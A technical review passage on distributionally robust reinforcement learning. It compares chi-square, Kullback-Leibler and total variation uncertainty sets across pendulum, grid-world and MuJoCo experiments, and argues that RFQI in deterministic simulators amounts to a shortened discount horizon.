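Mandal and colleagues tested their chi-square method on only one control task with neural networks, but with tighter controls. The policy has to swing a pendulum up and balance it, using torques of −2, 0 or 2. A faulty actuator reverses each nonzero torque with probability p. Training takes place at p = 0.10. With a chi-square radius of 0.25, the uncertainty set contains the faulty pendulum as long as

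(p − 0.10)² / (0.10 × 0.90) ≤ 0.25

which holds up to p = 0.25.

For each random seed, one controller was first trained for 150,000 steps with Double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces overestimation. Three copies of this controller then continued training, starting with the same data. One copy kept ordinary targets, while the other two switched to robust targets, one with linear dual functions and the other with neural networks. Each copy collected another 90,000 transitions at p = 0.10 and received the same number of Q-network updates.

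Mandal and colleagues chose the settings on five seeds and reported results on ten new ones. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes, using the same starting positions and random draws for the faults for every method. They averaged the episodes for each seed before computing confidence intervals, so the intervals include the variation between training runs.

At p = 0 and p = 0.05, the robust and ordinary policies differed little. From p = 0.10 upwards, the robust policies did better, and their advantage grew towards the boundary of the set. At p = 0.25, the robust policy with linear dual functions earned 129 more points per episode than the ordinary policy (95% interval 95 to 164), and the one with neural dual functions earned 125 more (95% interval 86 to 165).

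In the standard version of this task, a pendulum hanging straight down loses about 9.9 points per step. A gain of 129 points is therefore equivalent to spending about 13 fewer of the 200 steps in that position. The improvement is moderate but consistent. The interval implies that the gain had a standard deviation of about 48 points across seeds, so the robust policy would rarely do worse on a given seed.

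The test suits chi-square sets because it changes only how often reversals occur and adds no new kind of transition. The robust copies also received 5,000 updates to their dual functions for every 1,000 updates to the Q-network, while the ordinary copy received no equivalent updates. Mandal and colleagues present the experiment as a study of whether the method works with neural networks, not as a benchmark against other robust methods.

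### A learned dual variable in an online method

Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, combine online training with a learned dual variable, the multiplier λ, which a network outputs for each state and action. They use Kullback-Leibler sets, and their main idea is to increase the radius gradually during training. They argue that a large radius from the start makes learning unstable or too cautious.

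The dual variable controls the pace. Since the dual formula contains the term −λρ, a small increase in the radius lowers the worst-case expectation by λ times that increase. Over all future steps, the robust value falls by γ/(1 − γ) times the average λ. The algorithm combines two forces on the radius: a pull of strength α towards a target chosen by the user, and a push downwards in proportion to this cost. If the radius settles above zero, it does so at

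target − γ × (average λ) / (2α(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.99, α = 1 and an average λ of 0.01, the radius ends up about 0.5 below its target. The final policy may therefore have trained against a much smaller uncertainty set than the user specified.

Satheesh and colleagues tested the method with PPO on four MuJoCo tasks, with five seeds each. They added noise to the observations, replaced some actions with random ones, or rescaled the simulator's physical parameters at the start of each episode. The table gives the average returns when each parameter could change by up to 10% or up to 50%.

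| Task | Maximum change | Ordinary PPO | Fixed radius | Self-paced radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 10% | 1,468 | 1,517 | 2,339 |
| Half-Cheetah | 50% | 386 | 478 | 935 |
| Walker2d | 10% | 1,625 | 477 | 2,015 |
| Walker2d | 50% | 611 | 293 | 636 |
| Hopper | 10% | 1,083 | 529 | 1,280 |
| Hopper | 50% | 416 | 267 | 474 |
| Humanoid | 10% | 133 | 132 | 216 |
| Humanoid | 50% | 127 | 128 | 215 |

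Robust training at a fixed radius scored below ordinary PPO on Hopper and on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, under every type and level of perturbation. On Half-Cheetah, it scored slightly higher than PPO when the physics changed, but the 95% interval at the 10% perturbation level was 1,517 ± 706, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

These results seem to contradict the RFQI tests, in which a fixed radius worked well. One likely reason is that Panaganti and colleagues tried five radii and used the best, while Satheesh and colleagues set a high radius and included this baseline to highlight the problems of training without a gradual increase. The methods also differ in uncertainty set, learning algorithm and data source, so the comparison does not show that fixed radii work only offline.

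The way the algorithm computes its targets may also contribute to the low scores. The pseudocode uses single recorded transitions, for which the Kullback-Leibler dual reduces to the ordinary next-state value minus λρ. If the implementation follows the pseudocode, a large fixed radius mostly subtracts a learned penalty from the target, and the low scores may not result from protection against changed dynamics.

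The self-paced version did better than PPO under every change of physics in the table. Satheesh and colleagues report an average gain of 24.1% over ordinary training and over fixed or simpler schedules for the radius. But as the physics change more, from the 10% level to the 50% level, the advantage shrinks from 24% to 4% on Walker2d and from 18% to 14% on Hopper. If a method protects against changed dynamics, its advantage should grow, as it did for RFQI on Hopper and for the chi-square method on the pendulum. The self-paced version's advantage grows clearly on Half-Cheetah, from 59% to 143%. On Humanoid it grows only from 62% to 70%, which is small given how much the self-paced scores varied between seeds.

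Gradually increasing the radius may therefore have improved training in general. The PPO baseline was probably far from the best policy, so it could have improved without becoming more robust. Its return on Hopper was 1,083 with changes of at most 10%, whereas RFQI earned about 3,000 on Hopper with a 30% change in damping, although the tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. On Humanoid, a simulated human-shaped robot, PPO earned almost the same low return at both levels, so those results are weak evidence about its robustness to physical changes.

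### Domain randomisation and adversarial training

Robotics researchers often use domain randomisation to prepare a policy for changed dynamics. They train it in many versions of a simulator, with randomly drawn masses, friction coefficients or delays, and maximise the average return. Adversarial training adds a second learner that chooses disturbances, such as pushes on the robot, to reduce the first learner's reward.

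The policy learned through domain randomisation depends on how often each version of the simulator appears in training. In the earlier two-route robot example, the fast route was worth 100 if the feet were sound and about 50 if they were worn, while the slow route was worth 80 in both cases. If half of the training versions have worn feet, the fast route averages 75 and the policy learns to take the slow one. If a quarter do, the fast route averages 88 and the policy takes it. A policy trained on a worst-case objective over the same two versions takes the slow route whatever the proportions. This is safer if worn feet are common, but gives up reward if they are rare.

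Both methods need a simulator that the experimenter can change or disturb, while RFQI needs only data from one system. A fair comparison must therefore either give RFQI data from several models or restrict the other methods to one. The soft-robust learners were the RFQI baselines closest to domain randomisation, since they also train on several models to achieve good average performance. Panaganti and colleagues did not include an adversarial method.

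The baseline that Satheesh and colleagues call domain randomisation scored below ordinary PPO on Hopper and Walker2d under every perturbation. However, they state that their comparison methods vary the radius of the uncertainty set, so this baseline probably draws random radii rather than the random masses or friction coefficients that robotics researchers use. Its low scores should therefore not count against domain randomisation as practised in robotics.

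### The cost at the nominal model

No policy can have a higher expected return on the nominal model than the best non-robust policy, so a robust policy can at best match it there. If a robust learner scores higher than a non-robust one at the nominal setting, either the non-robust learner was not fully trained or the test measures something other than the training objective.

The pendulum result is harder to interpret because the robust policies were already ahead at p = 0.10, the fault probability used in training. The scores are undiscounted, while training used a discount factor of 0.99, but over 200 steps this probably explains little of the lead. The lower robust targets may have counteracted overestimated Q-values, which would help at any fault probability. Subtracting the lead at p = 0.10 from the 129-point lead at p = 0.25 would better estimate the protection against more frequent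 faults.

For the PPO tests, the returns under parameter changes of up to 10% are the nearest substitute for a nominal score. At that level, training with a fixed radius reduced PPO's return by 51% on Hopper and 71% on Walker2d. It made almost no difference on Humanoid, and any effect on Half-Cheetah was indistinguishable from noise. The self-paced version showed no reduction on any task, but a poorly trained baseline can hide a reduction.

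Panaganti and colleagues do not state FQI's return on the unperturbed robots in their text, and they discuss the nominal setting mainly in connection with TD3. They say FQI drops to 4,300 on Half-Cheetah, so it must have started higher. Without its starting return, we cannot tell how much of the 1,200-point difference under changed stiffness comes from robustness to the change and how much was there before it.

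Mandal and colleagues could compute everything exactly in a small grid world, which gives the clearest measurement of how much performance a robust policy loses under the nominal dynamics. A walker must reach a goal without stepping off a cliff, and with probability p it moves in one of the three directions it did not choose. Next to the cliff, it falls with probability p/3 per step unless it chooses to step off. This probability is 3.3% at the training value of p = 0.10 and 6.5% at the edge of the uncertainty set, where p is about 0.195.

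The robust and ordinary learners used the same run of six million transitions. Mandal and colleagues calculated each policy's value by solving its Bellman equations, which avoids the noise of test episodes, and averaged the results over 25 seeds. The ordinary policy was better near p = 0.10, but the robust policy avoided the cliff more and stayed closer to the exact robust policy's performance as p rose towards the edge of the set.

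## Whether the guarantees cover the perturbations tested

The tests on Hopper and Half-Cheetah changed physical parameters such as joint stiffness. RFQI's guarantee applied directly only if the changed simulators were in the uncertainty set, and most of them were not.

### Changed parameters in a deterministic simulator

CartPole, Hopper and Half-Cheetah start from a random position, but after that the current state and action determine the next state. Suppose a stiffer joint moves Hopper's next state from x to a nearby state y. The nominal model gives x probability 1, and the changed model gives y probability 1. The total variation distance between the two distributions is therefore 1, the maximum, however close x and y are.

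A total variation ball of radius 0.5 contains only models that still reach x with probability at least 0.5, so it excludes the stiffer robot, as does a ball of any other radius below 1. A ball of radius 1 contains every model, but it is useless for planning because every target equals the immediate reward. Chi-square and Kullback-Leibler sets exclude the stiffer robot at any radius because it reaches y, which has zero probability under P°.

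Random faults are different, because they leave some probability on the nominal next state.

| Change | Total variation distance from P° | In the ball of radius 0.5? | In a chi-square or Kullback-Leibler set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New stiffness, damping or gravity, deterministic simulator | 1 wherever the next state changes | No | No |
| Another action replaces the chosen one with probability q, deterministic simulator | At most q | Yes, if q ≤ 0.5 | No |
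| Probability of a torque reversal rises from 0.10 to p | p − 0.10 | Yes, up to p = 0.60 | Yes, if the radius is large enough |

The CartPole test in which each action had a 40% chance of perturbation was therefore probably inside RFQI's set, which had a radius of 0.5.

Real robots are noisy, and noise brings the total variation distance below 1. Suppose the next state is a single number with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, and a parameter change shifts its mean by d. The distance is then 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A ball of radius 0.5 therefore covers shifts of up to about 1.35σ. Halving the noise halves this limit, so the same radius protects a less noisy robot against a smaller range of physical changes.

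Wasserstein sets suit physical parameters better because they measure how far the next state moves, although the user must decide how to weigh changes in position against changes in velocity. The Sinkhorn sets of Lu and colleagues are similar, but if the prior ν is continuous, they exclude every deterministic model, including P° when the system is deterministic. Adding a little noise to the next states avoids this.

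### A lower bound for models outside the set

The changed system may lie outside the set and still treat the policy no worse than the worst model inside it. Let V_rob be the robust value of a policy π, and let P be the model of the real system. Suppose that in every state s, with a = π(s),

Σ P(s'|s,a)V_rob(s') ≥ min over p in 𝒫_sa of Σ p(s')V_rob(s')

Then the policy's value under P is at least V_rob in every state.

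The proof takes three steps. Let T_P be the ordinary Bellman update for π under P, which adds the reward to the discounted average next value.

1. V_rob equals the reward plus γ times the right-hand side of the condition, so the condition gives T_P V_rob ≥ V_rob.
2. T_P preserves inequalities because it takes averages. Applying it again gives T_P² V_rob ≥ T_P V_rob ≥ V_rob, and so on.
3. Repeated updates converge to the policy's value under P, which is therefore at least V_rob.

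*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) characterises the robust value through a similar inequality, which must hold for every model in the set, but the lower bound requires it only for the real system.

If the next states in the earlier gamble have robust values of 10, 6 and 0, their worst-case average at ρ = 0.2 is 4.8. A changed system that always leads to the state worth 6 is at distance 0.7, far outside the set, but it satisfies the condition because 6 exceeds 4.8. A system that leads to the state worth 10 with probability 0.4 and the state worth 0 with probability 0.6 is closer, at distance 0.4, but it violates the condition because its average is only 4.

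For a deterministic robot with a lowest value of zero, the condition becomes V_rob(y) ≥ (1 − ρ)V_rob(x). At ρ = 0.5, the state y that the changed robot reaches must be worth at least half as much as the state x that the nominal robot would have reached. Hopper with a slightly stiffer joint should usually satisfy this while it is well balanced, because one step of the standard task lasts only 0.008 seconds, so x and y are close together. The condition is least likely to hold when Hopper is about to fall, because x may still count as upright and y as fallen.

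Even when the perturbed dynamics lie inside the uncertainty set, the guaranteed return can be very low. A deterministic robot that receives a reward of 1 per step and never falls has an ordinary value of 100 at γ = 0.99, but its robust value at ρ = 0.5 is 1.98. A robot that collapses after two steps exceeds that bound, with a return of 1.99. CartPole also gives a reward of 1 per step, so the bound is just as low there and does not explain RFQI's 75% gain, although the perturbation probably lay inside the set.

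Small violations of the condition can also remove the guarantee. If the inequality fails by at most e in every state, the same proof gives a bound that is lower by γe/(1 − γ), which is 99e here. A shortfall of 0.02 would therefore cancel the entire bound of 1.98. At ρ = 0.01 the robust value would be about 50, which is a useful guarantee, but y would have to be worth at least 99% as much as x on every step.

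A user with some transitions from the changed system could roughly check the condition. They would average the learned robust values of the new next states and compare the result with the worst-case average that RFQI computed for the same states and actions. This takes less data than learning a new policy, but errors in the learned values would affect both sides of the comparison.

### RFQI with a horizon of about two steps

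When transitions are deterministic and a fail-state has value zero, exact RFQI equals FQI with discount factor γ(1 − ρ). Panaganti and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and selected ρ = 0.5 for CartPole and Hopper, which gives a discount factor of 0.495. The weights on rewards then sum to 1.98, and 97% of that total falls on the first five steps, which last 0.04 seconds in Hopper.

| Radius | Equivalent discount factor | Sum of weights on rewards |
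|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary FQI) | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 50.3 |
| 0.2 (smallest in the grid search) | 0.792 | 4.8 |
| 0.3 (selected for Half-Cheetah) | 0.693 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 (selected for CartPole and Hopper) | 0.495 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 (largest in the grid search) | 0.396 | 1.7 |

The grid search therefore tried no setting between a horizon of about 5 steps and FQI's horizon of 100.

The practical version of RFQI approximates the best dual variable, but errors in the dual network can only lower the targets here, so they cannot lengthen the horizon. Anyone who retrains the agents with the published code could check for the short horizon by looking at the Q-values. For a Hopper policy that earns 3 per step, these should be about 6 or less under RFQI with ρ = 0.5, compared with about 300 under an accurate FQI.

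*Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) proves that using a contamination set is equivalent to using a smaller discount factor, and presents this as an example of how limited such sets are. In a deterministic simulator, the full total variation ball gives the same targets as a contamination set, so the criticism also applies to RFQI in these tests.

The two methods would give different targets if transitions were random. With γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.2, lowering the discount factor to 0.72 gives both the gamble and the safer action a target of 5.90, while the total variation target is 5.32 for the gamble and 5.90 for the safer action. A dual network can therefore add information that a smaller discount factor lacks, but only if the data contain random outcomes.

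### Possible sources of the measured gain

RFQI's policy looks only a few hundredths of a second ahead, which should be too short to plan a hop. It could still hop because the practical version considers only actions similar to the recorded ones, which came largely from policies trained to hop. The Q-function is then used only to choose among actions that mostly keep the robot moving. FQI has the same restriction, so this alone cannot explain why RFQI did better, but it may be why such a short horizon works.

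Given that restriction, a short horizon could help in two ways. First, it could limit how much error builds up in the Q-function. If every update adds an error of 0.1 in the same direction, the total approaches 10 with a discount factor of 0.99, but only about 0.2 with 0.495. Differences in immediate reward between actions stay the same size, so they are easier to detect when the accumulated error is smaller. This benefit would also appear on the unperturbed robot.

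Predictions over two steps also depend less on the exact stiffness of a joint than predictions over a hundred. This would give real protection against changed dynamics, but a user could get it by lowering γ, without a dual network.

Robust updates can also help when the dynamics do not change. *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used uncertainty sets for datasets that cover only some states and actions. In its simulations with partial coverage, the robust method did better than standard dynamic programming and about as well as methods that lower rewards where data are scarce. Part of RFQI's gain could likewise come from handling a limited dataset better.

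A related literature connects robustness with regularisation, which means adding a penalty to the learning objective. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* and its earlier version, *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021), prove that planning for the worst rewards is equivalent to regularising the policy when the rewards are uncertain and the transitions are known. If the rewards for the actions in a state can change by any vector of length up to α, the worst change lowers the expected reward by α times the length of the vector of action probabilities. With two actions, the reduction is α if the policy always picks the same one and 0.71α if it picks each with equal probability, so the penalty is larger for policies that concentrate on one action.

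This result shows that an algorithm with no explicit uncertainty set can have a robustness guarantee, which is a reason to compare RFQI with simpler forms of regularisation as well as with unmodified FQI. The result does not cover changed transitions, so it does not explain the Hopper tests.

The most informative missing control is FQI with a discount factor of 0.495 on CartPole and Hopper and 0.693 on Half-Cheetah, using the same datasets, networks and candidate actions as RFQI. To give both methods the same number of attempts, the experimenter should try five discount factors for FQI, from 0.792 down to 0.396, one for each radius in the grid search.

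If this version of FQI matched RFQI, the dual network would have added nothing in these simulators. If RFQI still did better, the cause would have to be in the details of training, because the exact algorithms are identical when transitions are deterministic. A second control could take actions directly from the generative model, without a Q-function, to measure how much of the return comes from imitating the data. Both controls should also run on the unperturbed robots, to distinguish better learning from protection against change.

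### Choosing the radius

The gamble shows how quickly a total variation set becomes pessimistic. The next table keeps the next-state values fixed and uses γ = 0.9.

| ρ | Worst-case probabilities of 10, 6 and 0 | Gamble's target | Safer action's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 7.12 | 7.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 6.22 | 6.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 5.32 | 5.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 4.42 | 5.28 |
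| 0.4 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 3.52 | 4.67 |
| 0.5 | 0, 0.3, 0.7 | 2.62 | 4.06 |

A radius of ρ = 0.1 is enough to favour the safer action. A larger radius can lead to a policy that gives up good future outcomes altogether. For example, a third action that gives an immediate reward of 5 and ends the task is the worst of the three at ρ = 0 but the best at ρ = 0.4. The effect is stronger in the full algorithm because the next-state values also fall as ρ rises.

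One way to choose the radius is from a confidence region, a set that contains the true P° with a chosen probability. A standard bound for n records of one state-action pair with S possible next states gives a 95% total variation radius of

√(ln((2^S − 2)/0.05)/(2n))

For the gamble, 100 records give a radius of 0.15 and 10,000 give 0.015. With 1,000 possible next states, 10,000 records of the same state-action pair still give a radius of 0.19, and 100 records give a radius above 1, which excludes no distribution. Panaganti and colleagues (2023) stress this dependence on the number of states and say that a bound in related work is too favourable because it omits it. Their uncertainty sets allow a different radius for each state-action pair, so pairs with more records can have smaller radii.

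With continuous states, most state-action pairs occur only once, so this bound gives no useful radius without further assumptions. A confidence region also covers only the uncertainty about P°, so it does not account for a joint that stiffens after the data are recorded.

Physical knowledge is a better guide when a known fault may become more frequent. If engineers expect up to 15 more torque reversals per 100 commands, a total variation radius of 0.15 covers the change. No total variation radius below 1 covers a change in stiffness. An engineer with a simulator could instead compute how far the new stiffness moves the next state and use the largest shift as a Wasserstein radius. It may be simpler for that engineer to build the uncertainty set from a few plausible stiffness values, as Li and colleagues do with demand rates.

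The last option is to try several radii and keep the one that scores best. This gives the robust method an unfair advantage if the scores come from the perturbed tests used in the final comparison. Tuning also means that the radius no longer describes the system. Taken literally, ρ = 0.5 means that on any step Hopper might have a 50% chance of collapsing, which a stiffer joint would not plausibly cause. In a deterministic simulator, a tuned radius is more naturally seen as a tuned discount factor.

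### A test with the perturbation inside the set

The pendulum experiment by Mandal and colleagues avoids most of these problems because its chi-square set contains every reversal probability up to 25%. Up to that limit, a policy's robust value is a lower bound on its performance, with no further condition on the changed system. The same is true in their grid world for changes within its set.

The short-horizon explanation does not apply to the pendulum either. Where a reversal does harm, the worst model gives the two next states probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. These add up to 1, so no probability goes to a fail-state and the discount factor stays at 0.99. The robust target differs from the ordinary one only where the two next states have different values, and a smaller discount factor cannot make that distinction.

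The uncertainty set still contains more than the faults tested. Because it is rectangular, it includes a motor that reverses 25% of commands in states where this does harm and none in states where it would help. The best robust policy may therefore be more cautious than it needs to be for a motor with one fixed reversal probability.

Mandal and colleagues also tested probabilities above 25%, which they describe as stress tests outside the set. The lower-bound argument is less useful for these tests than for a stiffer joint because, with only two possible next states, any probability above 25% violates the condition wherever a reversal lowers the robust value.

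The set is also specific to torque reversals. A heavier pendulum would reach next states that have zero probability under P°, so its dynamics would lie outside a chi-square set of any radius.
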